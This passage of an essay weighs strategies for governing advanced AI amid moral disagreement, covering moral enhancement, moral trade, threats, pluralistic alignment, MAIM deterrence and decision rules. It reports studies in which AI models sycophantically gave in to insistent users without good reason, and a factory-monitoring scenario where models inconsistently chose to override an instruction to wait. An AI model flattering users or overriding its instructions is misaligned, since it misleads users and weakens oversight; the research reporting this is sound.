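Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, was for years the most promising candidate. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) had men inhale either oxytocin or a placebo and then decide how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the stranger chose how much to return. Of the 29 men who took oxytocin, 13 sent everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who took the placebo. Strangers who took oxytocin did not return more, so even this result was evidence only of an effect on trust, not on trustworthiness.

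The finding that oxytocin increases trust has not held up well. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020), including one of the original researchers, repeated the study with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust. In an exploratory analysis, they saw tentative signs of an effect among people who were not very trusting to begin with. Anthony Lane and colleagues (2016) had already reported that journals kept rejecting their papers on oxytocin experiments that found no effect. When they combined all the results from their laboratory, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

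Some of the positive findings are also discouraging. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) found that oxytocin made Dutch men favour other Dutch people over foreigners. That experiment was also small and deserves the same caution as the others. But if the finding is right, oxytocin strengthens the loyalty to one's own group that Persson and Savulescu hoped to overcome. No drug is known to make healthy people reliably more altruistic towards strangers and future generations.

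### If the change stops halfway

Moral inquiry would probably be useful even if it were never finished, because people can act on what they have learned so far. But restraint that only some powers observe could be worse than none. If four powers were able to settle space and three held back to reflect, the fourth could take what they left, and the least reflective power would shape the future.

Partial moral enhancement would help with problems where each person's contribution helps. If a tenth of people became more willing to give to the poor or pay for clean energy, the world would be somewhat better, even if nobody else changed. Partial enhancement would do little against a weapon that any one person could use. In a competition it could do harm, since people who had become more trusting would be easier to exploit, and companies that slowed down out of conscience would leave the lead to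 those that didn't.

A treatment could also improve some of a person's moral capacities and not others. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Moral Bioenhancement Is Dangerous* (2015) that good judgement depends on a balance between capacities such as empathy and reasoning. Someone with much more empathy but no better reasoning might give everything to the victim in front of them and neglect a thousand others. Agar is less worried about treatments that bring people with a moral deficit up to the normal range, because we know from experience what a workable balance looks like there.

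### When survival seems to require moral unity

If everyone's survival depends on a change in values, each person who refuses to change looks like a threat to everyone else. Suppose officials believe that one refuser adds a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to 820 expected deaths, and almost anything they did to him would seem justified. Nobody could measure such a probability, so the officials who wanted to use force would also supply the estimate used to justify it.

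Governments have used moral transformation to justify violence before. In 1966 the Chinese Communist Party said its Cultural Revolution would touch people "to their very souls". The sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died in the campaign. Its leaders were also fighting for power, but the demand for correct thinking let them accuse anyone of being an enemy.

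Some advocates of moral enhancement would make it compulsory. In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because those who need them most are least likely to want them. They can point out that schooling is already compulsory and tries to teach children right from wrong, but a pupil can later reject what a teacher said, whereas a drug may alter the feelings that would have led her to object. Parker Crutchfield (2019) argued that a compulsory programme should also be secret, partly because people would then feel less interference in their lives. But secrecy would also prevent citizens from finding out that their government had made a mistake. Vojin Rakić defends voluntary enhancement instead, which avoids the coercion but would miss the people Persson and Savulescu fear most.

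Defenders of the long reflection are more wary. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill grants that some twentieth-century utopian movements did extraordinary harm, and he warns against proposals built on a narrow ideal. The long reflection is supposed to prevent anyone from imposing such an ideal. Ord likewise worries that a world government could lead to global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. He would make even the commitment to avoid extinction very hard to overturn, like the basic rules in a constitution, but not absolute.

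These are good answers to the charge that the plan would force a particular morality on people, but someone would still have to enforce the waiting. A believer who is certain of God's will, or a settler who wants to leave for another star, would have to obey a rule based on other people's uncertainty. *Reading List Preview* raises the related worry that people who had reflected for a long time might conclude that anyone who still disagreed hadn't reflected enough, and lose sympathy for them.

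MacAskill suggests locking in a process of deliberation but leaving its outcome open. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* compares this to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The comparison also shows how a process can favour the people who design it. The delegates of 1787 barred Congress for twenty years from banning the import of slaves, and the people with most reason to object were excluded from the convention.

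## Plans that expect disagreement to last

Disagreement-tolerant strategies rely on bargains, institutions, threats or defences meant to work for people with their existing values, even if they may never share a view of the good. These plans still need some agreement, since even a threat fails if the other side doesn't know what would trigger it.

### Trading across moral views

Toby Ord introduced the idea of moral trade in a 2015 article in the journal *Ethics*. In a moral trade, people with different moral views make a deal that each thinks improves the world. For example, a vegetarian might give part of her income to fight poverty if a colleague who worries about poverty stops eating meat. Suppose each promise takes away 10 units of whatever its maker cares about and adds 50 units of whatever the other person cares about. Both gain 40 units without changing their moral views.

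Ord pointed out that each person must trust that the other will keep the promise and wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. The vegetarian gains nothing if her colleague was about to give up meat on his doctor's advice.

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will ever share precise values, but they think trade could work with far less agreement. It might be enough if a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, reached the right moral view and had something to offer everyone else. If most people cared only slightly how they treated digital minds, the few who cared a great deal could pay them to treat those minds well.

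The gains could be enormous if groups want different things. In one example, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 galaxies and the majority has 90 percent of the power. The majority assigns 99 points to the Milky Way and 1 point to all the others combined, while the minority assigns 0.1 points to each galaxy.

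| Arrangement | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Divide every galaxy 90 to 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Majority takes the Milky Way, minority takes the rest | 99 | 99.9 |

Both groups get nearly everything they want, but only because the majority cares little about distant galaxies. If the majority also assigned 0.1 points to each one, it would lose as much as the minority gained from every galaxy it gave up, and the two groups would have nothing to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with similar values can be the worst trading partners. Two believers who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes one use of resources satisfies both sides, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create a society that has both.

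Trade also requires power to stay fairly widely spread. If a handful of people control everything, the right moral view may have no supporters among them, and they have no need to bargain for anyone else's consent. A majority vote can do similar damage by banning something that only a minority values. The timing of the bargain also matters, because people who are not yet rich may settle for comfort and security, but once they have those, they may want as many galaxies as they can get.

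Deals must also be enforceable. Today a government can't reliably bind its successors for a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent systems could make contracts unbreakable and find bargains that people would miss. But this assumes people can already control such systems. Trade on this scale could therefore help people decide what to do with superintelligence, but it wouldn't help them survive building it.

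Some people refuse to trade at all. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that involved giving up something they held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money to a deal made the people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence. They responded better when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. Moral traders might therefore do better to offer sacrifices than payments, but people may refuse to trade some values for either.

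### Threats

The main weakness of bargaining is that a party can gain by threatening to make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he pays her. Whether he pays or not, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Threats can do great harm even if people rarely carry them out. Suppose 2 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats and the rest are spent well, and that each unit spent on threats does 40 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. The total value is then 0.98 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.18, so the threats have destroyed over four-fifths of the possible value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

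The obvious answer, a law against threats, would require someone to define a threat. If Alice already runs a factory farm, her offer to close it for a fee is a moral trade, but if she opened it to collect the fee, the offer is extortion. Telling them apart requires knowing what she would have done otherwise, which Ord's traders already had to take on trust. A rich farmer and an animal activist may never agree on the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. They say they haven't studied the problem deeply, and that researchers publish little on it because spreading the ideas could encourage threats.

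Tobias Baumann suggested a technical remedy in 2018. An AI system could adopt an extra goal, such as preventing the creation of some harmless object, and give it as much weight as its real goals. An extortionist might then threaten to create that object instead of threatening to hurt anyone. This would work only if extortionists believed the system really had the extra goal and found it at least as good a target as the real ones.

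### Local norms and many authorities

Trade is mostly a plan for dividing up the future. Leibo and colleagues focus more on how AI systems should behave among people who disagree now. They reject the Axiom of Rational Convergence, and instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they ask an older question, "How can we live together?" Their answer is the appropriateness framework, in which a system should behave as the people in a particular setting expect.

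The framework has four principles.

1. *Contextual grounding.* The system needs to know where it is and whom it is dealing with. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support line.
2. *Community customization.* Communities shape the rules for the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
3. *Continual adaptation.* The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release, because norms change.
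4. *Polycentric governance.* Many overlapping authorities share the decisions, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators, and each has a defined role.

The word "polycentric" comes from work by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations without central government control or private ownership. These people monitored one another, punished violations lightly at first, and settled disputes cheaply. In a polycentric system for AI, a school might set rules for its tutoring software, a regulator might control what the software did with children's data, and a court might hear complaints about both.

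This arrangement also has a safety purpose. Leibo and colleagues expect some people and machines to seek power whatever anyone does. They think the greater danger is one of them gaining overwhelming power, so they would rather strengthen the institutions that prevent this than try to perfect every system's motives.

But local norms can't contain a danger that crosses every border. If one community allows its AI to help design viruses, those viruses can spread to its neighbours. Ostrom found that successful commons usually had clear boundaries, so members knew who could use the resource and could exclude everyone else. A pandemic or an escaped superintelligence has no such boundary. The fisheries she studied could also survive a few cheats, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a single violation could be fatal.

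Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this. The company that supplies the underlying model would keep "fundamental safety guardrails" in place while others adapted the model for their own settings. A few companies, or the governments that regulate them, would therefore set these rules for everyone. Local communities could set their own rules on jokes, manners and much else, but not on viruses. The guardrails would also do little about a developer who built a separate model without them.

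Leibo and colleagues criticise other safety researchers for neglecting two collective action problems: getting a costly plan started when everyone waits for someone else to act, and stopping people from enjoying the benefits without contributing. They observe that even preventing extinction becomes controversial once someone has to say what it will cost and who will pay. Their own plan has the same difficulties. They hope for feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when a powerful AI tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to build them.

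### Systems that represent many views

An AI system used by a billion people might represent their values even though it can't share them all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this, which a system might use to answer someone who asks whether euthanasia should be legal.

| Form | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
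| Overton pluralism | Sets out every reasonable answer | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a chosen perspective, such as Catholic or utilitarian | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and the system may fall back on stereotypes |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so it says yes 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of them would | Someone must choose the population, and harmful opinions appear in proportion to their popularity |

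In politics, the "Overton window" is the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population would agree with it. They reported early evidence that the usual training on human preferences makes models less pluralistic in the distributional sense, because it rewards the answer that the average rater likes. The doctoral thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* proposes a further round of training, on more than 40 datasets, that improves a model's ability to represent varied views while still following instructions.

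Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) suggest in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that better coverage of opinions would not be enough, because a model can express every view across all its conversations and still tell each user only what that user already thinks. In their example, a user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency, and the model first advises against it but gives in when the user insists. To test real models, they wrote 198 short exchanges in which a user states a contested view and then insists on it without giving any new reason.

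Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 percent of the exchanges. Independent coders found a good reason for only 18 percent of its changes of position. GPT-4o did worse on a subset of 100 exchanges, with figures of 81 and 11 percent. Both models are now old, the researchers chose the topics, and the users were deliberately pushy, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But they do show that a model can echo each user's views and still look pluralistic to a researcher who averages over users.

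Steerable pluralism also assumes that a model can hold a position steadily. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this on nine models in three invented jobs. In one, the model monitors a factory, detects a chemical leak, and must either intervene or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. The researchers checked whether the model chose consistently when they reworded the scenario without changing any morally relevant fact. They didn't treat either choice as correct.

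None of the nine models was consistent in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model made a given choice by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job. Three scripted dilemmas are a small sample, and some models did almost perfectly on the chemical leak. But a community that had carefully chosen its values could still get the opposite decision because someone phrased a report differently.

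A system can also give correct answers while applying the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one area, models that reached their decisions in very different ways were about equally accurate in their final answers. A hospital that checked only the answers might not notice that its system was applying another hospital's priorities until an unusual case came up.

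Other critics think that the three forms leave out politics. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that they don't adequately account for how institutions and unequal power shape the views a system is supposed to represent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is only ever aligned with particular people, to some degree and with some harm to others. He notes that the set of values everyone shares shrinks quickly as the group grows. If each of 100 people independently accepted 95 percent of a list of principles, they would unanimously accept less than 1 percent of it. Real people influence one another, so they would share more than that, but LaCroix expects the principles they share to be too abstract to guide a machine. He concludes that institutions will have to keep negotiating whom a system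 serves.

Somebody still has to set the limits of pluralism. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, would allow pluralism only above an "objective floor". It notes that leading pluralists also accept the need for constraints. A floor is sensible, because without one a user could steer a model towards a terrorist's outlook. But people who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about whether it belongs above or below the floor.

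### Deterrence between rivals

Rival governments might restrain each other even if they don't share a minimal set of values. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if a great power saw a rival building a superintelligence that could dominate or destroy it, it would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. If each power expects this, neither has much reason to start such a project.

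MAIM's name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, while under MAIM a state attacks a rival's dangerous project before the rival can finish it. "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium partly because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and partly because governments lack good ways to verify one.

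*Superintelligence Strategy* describes what the powers would have to do to keep MAIM stable. They would have to make clear what they would attack and how they would escalate. They would also have to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and watch each other closely enough to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. AI inspectors could eventually help with this monitoring.

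MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, tested the proposal against seven general conditions for deterrence and found problems with nearly all of them (*Refining MAIM*, 2025).

| Condition | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Only a short step may separate permitted AI work from a decisive advantage |
| Its rival can monitor the line | Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do |
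| Both sides know where the line is | AI speeds up research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses it |
| The rival is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it |
| The rival is willing to carry it out | An open attack could start a war |
| The threatened loss outweighs the gain | A delay may seem a small price for world dominance |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Leaders afraid of losing everything may gamble |

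Hendrycks's example of a red line was a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. He thinks such a project would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI replies that it might go faster, and that waiting until that point leaves almost no margin for error. A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify a war.

Sabotage can delay a project without stopping it. Engineers can restart training from a saved copy, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. If a project needs 24 months of work and a rival destroys three months' progress every six months, the project still finishes in about four years. To stop it, the rival would have to destroy progress as fast as the engineers made it, or threaten consequences beyond the project, such as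 a wider war.

Spies can also misjudge a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost far less than its American competitors. A government may miss such an advance until it is too late to respond, or mistake a new cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack for no reason.

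False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5 percent of years. Spies detect 90 percent of these bids, but they raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. In a century they would raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. It could wait for better evidence, but then it would miss more of the bids.

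*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that successfully protecting AI projects would make deterrence more dangerous. If the projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, states could threaten them only with missiles.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that the danger of conflict comes from superintelligence itself. States would be tempted to sabotage each other even without a written strategy, so critics should ask whether the proposed measures make the situation safer. That is a fair reply to objections to deterrence as such, but it doesn't make it easier to tell when a state has crossed the red line. MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals could monitor. Deterrence would then come close to the halt that Scher and colleagues want, though it would rely on threats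 instead of a signed agreement.

### Better defences

A country that can protect itself has less need to deter or persuade others. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters, vaccines and software that is hard to break into. People could build these without agreeing on who should govern AI or what it is for.

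These plans are appealing because a country can combine partial defences without needing permission from other countries. Suppose each person with an engineered disease would infect three others. Clean air in buildings prevents half of these infections, and a vaccine prevents 40 percent of the rest. Each person then infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, so the outbreak dies out, although neither defence would have been enough alone.

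The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also doubt that developers can ensure safety through the model alone. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they think email systems and web browsers are better places to stop fraud. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies because doing so would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

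Some attacks may defeat any defence. If the engineered disease infected ten people per case instead of three, each case would still infect three others despite the same air filters and vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A power station may run old software that engineers can't easily take offline to repair, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defenders to have decades, and the defenders would need them. A superintelligence that appeared within a few years could look for weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect.

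Defence can provoke a rival. A missile shield that protects a country from attack also protects it from retaliation if it strikes first. American and Soviet negotiators limited such shields in 1972 partly for this reason. An AI system that finds flaws in a country's own software will usually find them in a rival's software too, so the rival can't easily tell whether the system is meant for defence.

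Buterin's plan goes beyond defence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed new approval every week from several international bodies, and without that approval all the machines would stop. The halt would be much shorter than the one Scher and colleagues want, but governments would have to agree to install the chips before they knew whether they would need them.

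### Keeping many futures open

MacAskill's viatopia combines parts of several of these plans. It is a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. It would need defences against catastrophe, and it would let people with different views argue and trade. Its advantage over a utopia is that people can support it for conflicting reasons. A Muslim, a Marxist and a utilitarian could each prefer an open future to one in which either of the others had already won.

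That preference depends on the balance of power. Suppose three groups each value winning control of the future at 100, losing at 0, and living in an open society at 60. If all three have an equal chance of winning, a fight is worth about 33 to each, and all of them prefer the open society. But if one group comes to believe, after a breakthrough in AI, that its chance of winning is 80 percent, a fight is worth 80 to that group and it prefers to fight. Viatopia would then have been only a modus vivendi, the kind of truce that Rawls expected to end when one side grew strong enough. It could last longer if the groups valued openness for its own sake, or doubted their own views enough to want the other groups to remain.

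People must also recognise which decisions would close off a future. They might all object to a dictatorship, but allowing parents to redesign their children's minds is much harder to classify. A liberal might think this keeps options open, while a religious conservative might see it as the end of humanity as God made it. Forbidding the practice would close off the liberal's future instead. In such cases, they can't keep every future open, so they need a way to choose that the loser will accept.

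### The agreement these plans still need

Every plan here replaces agreement about values with a smaller agreement about something else.

| Plan | What the parties must share | Who must share it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and resilience | Enough money and information to build the defences, and some sense of which ones are not provocative | Mostly each country by itself |
| Deterrence | A common reading of the red line and of what counts as an attack on it | The leading AI powers |
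| Pluralistic alignment | A floor that no user or community may go below | AI companies and whoever regulates them |
| Appropriateness framework | Guardrails for dangers that cross borders, and respect for one another's authority | Companies, governments and many communities |
| Moral trade | Rules of ownership, binding contracts and a ban on threats | Everyone with enough power to make a serious threat |
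| Viatopia | Limits on power and on irreversible decisions | Everyone who could take over or commit the rest |

Defence requires the least cooperation from other people, because most of its benefits don't depend on what they do. Deterrence involves only a few governments, and they don't have to trust each other, just as parties to a verified pact don't. But each must predict exactly what the other will treat as intolerable. Governments can endorse the same general principles for years while interpreting them differently, as the signatories of many treaties have, but one may bomb the other if they interpret a red line differently.

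A floor, or minimum set of rules, for AI systems covers far more people, but it can be short. Nearly everyone already condemns helping terrorists spread disease, each for their own reasons. The hard part is getting every capable developer to follow the rules, especially since anyone can download and alter an open model. Like a halt, a floor requires agreement on action, but developers would give up much less.

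The ban on threats is the most demanding requirement because it can't be neutral about values. It has to specify whose suffering counts, or someone could create suffering digital minds and deny having threatened anyone. It also needs a starting point for judging offers, and using the existing distribution of wealth and power will seem unfair to those who have little. A person who wants almost nothing that others could offer, but could frighten them a great deal, would lose by accepting the ban. The others might have to impose it on him, which they could do only while they were still stronger.

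## How to compare the two kinds of plan

Plans that tolerate disagreement also need some agreement, so depending on agreement is not enough reason to reject a plan. It is more useful to compare how likely each plan is to work if the agreement it needs comes about and if it doesn't.

### The case for giving up on consensus

Critics often dismiss consensus-dependent strategies with an argument in four steps.

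1. The world has rarely or never reached the kind of consensus the plan needs.
2. Without that consensus, the plan fails.
3. Other plans have better odds.
4. People should therefore drop the plan and work on the others.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. He notes that individual authors give their plan a 3 to 15 percent chance, and that they see about a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously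 impaired within ten years. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it largely intact for a decade is about 2 to 8 percent.

If a plan needs shared values, history strongly supports the claim that the consensus it requires is rare. The support is weaker if the plan needs only a common rule, because the estimated chance of a new arms ban was 20 or 55 percent, depending on which past cases one counted.

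The claim that a plan fails without consensus is often too strong. If the United States and China stopped developing AI for five years and then their agreement collapsed, researchers would still have had five more years to work on safety. The claim is more accurate for a plan such as using moral enhancement to protect against a weapon that any one person could use.

The claim critics most often leave unsupported is that other plans have better odds. A patient should still have an operation with a 10 percent chance of success if the only alternative is a drug that works 2 percent of the time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI and argue that each has its own serious difficulty.

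| How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | AI has kept improving, and companies are investing enormous amounts of money and talent in it |
| Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, though each developer gains by continuing |
| Powerful systems have goals that let humanity live | Their goals may conflict with ours, especially if resources are scarce and people try to control them |
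| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard sometimes fails, and more powerful systems require more reliable safeguards |

A ban is the only one of the four that needs worldwide agreement, but its difficulty doesn't make the other three any easier. Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over thousands of years, which makes oversight look harder than it would over the next decade. Even so, the objection that a ban has never been done applies equally to controlling a superintelligence.

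If superintelligence is too unlike anything before it for the record of treaties to apply, as supporters of a ban may argue, then the records behind the other plans don't apply either. Nuclear deterrence worked between governments that could count each other's missiles, and vaccines worked against germs, which can't plan ways to defeat them.

An unprecedented danger is therefore a reason to be less confident in every estimate. Suppose we estimate from history that one plan has a 10 percent chance of success and another has a 60 percent chance. If we give history half the weight by averaging each estimate with an assumed 50 percent, the chances become 30 and 55 percent. The gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25, but the second plan is still more likely to succeed.

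Even if all the premises are true, it doesn't follow that people should drop the consensus-dependent plan, because they may be able to work on several plans at once.

### A worked comparison

The example below compares three plans using invented figures. Plan C depends on consensus, and plan D tolerates disagreement. Plan S starts with measures that help in any case, such as defences and ways to monitor chips, and moves to a common halt if enough governments join.

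| Plan | Chance of success if consensus comes | Chance of success if it doesn't | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 5% | 5% | 35 points |
| D | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40 points |
| S | 70% | 35% | 35% | 20 points |

The most familiar rule is to choose the plan with the best overall chance of success, weighting each column by its probability. If p is the probability of consensus, plan C succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p. Plan D succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.1p. The two are equal when 0.75p = 0.35, so C is better than D only if the probability of consensus is above about 47 percent.

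Plan S succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.35p. It is the best of the three if p is between 20 and 60 percent, while D is best below that range and C above it. At the 20 percent estimate for an arms ban, S and D each have a 42 percent chance of success and C has a 22 percent chance. At 55 percent, the chances are 54 percent for S, 52 for C and about 46 for D. Someone who can't decide between those estimates therefore has a good reason to choose S.

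A planner who has no idea how likely consensus is could use the worst-case rule, which means comparing only the lowest figure in each row. The rule favours D, because D's chance of success never falls below 40 percent. It suits someone who must avoid a very bad result, but it would still favour D if consensus were 99 percent likely, when C would succeed about 89 percent of the time and D about 50 percent.

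Minimax regret takes missed opportunities into account. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best available plan in the same situation, and the rule ranks plans by their largest regret, smallest first. D falls 40 points short of C if consensus comes, and C falls 35 points short of D if it doesn't, so C ranks above D. S ranks above both because it is never more than 20 points short of the best plan.

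The worst-case rule and minimax regret rank C and D differently because the first counts only how badly a plan can do, while the second also counts the chance of success a cautious planner gives up. Oddly, minimax regret can also reverse its ranking of two plans when a new one becomes available, even if neither of the two has changed. Suppose a fourth plan succeeds 60 percent of the time without consensus and 10 percent of the time with it. C's largest regret rises to 55 points while D's stays at 40, so D now ranks above C.

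The 47 percent threshold depends heavily on how well D works. If attackers have the advantage and D's chances fall by 30 percentage points in both columns, C is better whenever the chance of consensus is above about 7 percent. But if the danger is greater than expected and every figure in the table halves, the threshold stays at 47 percent. Evidence about a particular defence or treaty can therefore favour one plan over the other, but general pessimism about AI doesn't.

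### Testing plans over many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making, a method for cases where people can list possible futures but can't agree how likely they are. Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims for better decisions rather than better predictions.

Analysts begin with a few candidate plans and a computer model of the situation. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that distinguish its failures from its successes. They then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early study by David Robalino and Lempert, who compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two in 1,611 simulated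 futures. The combination could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences differed and either people learned about new technologies by adopting them or the technologies improved greatly with wider use.

A similar study of AI plans could vary how fast the computation needed for superintelligence falls, how often inspectors catch cheating, and how long governments stay frightened after an accident. It might show that a halt fails mainly in futures where small groups can train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Planners could then add measures against this, or decide in advance to change course if training costs fell below a certain level. They couldn't learn what to fix from a single estimate, such as a 30 percent chance of success.

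The results would depend on the model. Economists have decades of data on taxes and energy, but nobody has data on how governments behave when a superintelligence is a year away. If the analysts left out a way a plan could fail, running more simulations would not reveal it.

Planners still have to choose between the revised plans. Lempert and colleagues favour plans that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call a version of this "robust satisficing". The planner decides what result would be good enough, then looks for the plan that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

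The choice of plan can depend on how high a chance of success the planner requires. If 40 percent is enough, plan D passes whatever the probability of consensus, while plan S passes only if consensus is at least 14 percent likely and plan C only if it is at least 41 percent likely. If the planner requires 50 percent, D passes only if consensus is certain, S if it is at least 43 percent likely, and C if it is at least 53 percent likely. The higher requirement therefore favours S over D, because S now passes at the lowest probability of consensus.

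Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper objection. Saying that one plan works in more futures than another requires counting the futures, and counting them equally looks much like treating them as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption the method was supposed to avoid. Plan S passes the 50 percent test over 57 percent of the possible values of p, and Plan C passes it over 47 percent, but that comparison matters only if the high values deserve as much weight as the low ones. For cases where analysts compare sets of probability estimates, they consider the reply that perhaps none of the estimates is uniquely correct. They find the objection harder to escape when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

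They also explain why a planner should look for a plan that is good enough in most cases instead of one that is best in most cases. They compare the choice to an election in which each probability estimate has a vote. If each estimate votes only for the plan that is best under it, C and S each win 40 percent of the range and D wins 20 percent. If someone then proposes two slightly different versions of S, the versions split its 40 percent and C comes first, although C has not improved. This doesn't happen if each estimate can vote for every plan that is good enough.

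There is little evidence that robust decision making leads to better long-term results, because people have not used it for long enough. Lempert and colleagues themselves wrote that experience would have to show whether it improves decisions. The method is still a good way to find weaknesses in a plan, and people can use it for that without accepting its rule for choosing one.

### Considerations missing from the table

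The table treats consensus as either reached or not reached, but governments might agree late, in part or for only a few years. If an agreement collapses, the conditions it leaves behind can matter as much as whether it was signed. If chip factories kept working during a halt, developers would have far more computing power when they began to race again. The collapse would be less dangerous if researchers had used the halt to build better safeguards.

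Time spent on one plan also can't be spent on another. In *Introducing Plan A*, which explains the AI 2040 proposal, Scott Alexander (2026) gives several reasons why a slowdown can't last indefinitely. Governments abandon treaties, and by his count the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. AI 2040 assumes that a cheating government could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Training also gets cheaper, and other dangers such as engineered pandemics continue while the world waits. A plan that needs fifty years of cooperation could therefore fail even if governments signed it tomorrow.

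According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), wrongly refusing to sign a halt treaty could lead to human extinction, while wrongly signing could deprive a country of economic, medical and military benefits and leave it behind countries that don't comply. Someone who thinks extinction would be 100 times as bad as those losses should support the halt if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The calculation should also include the risk that an attempt to enforce a halt starts a war.

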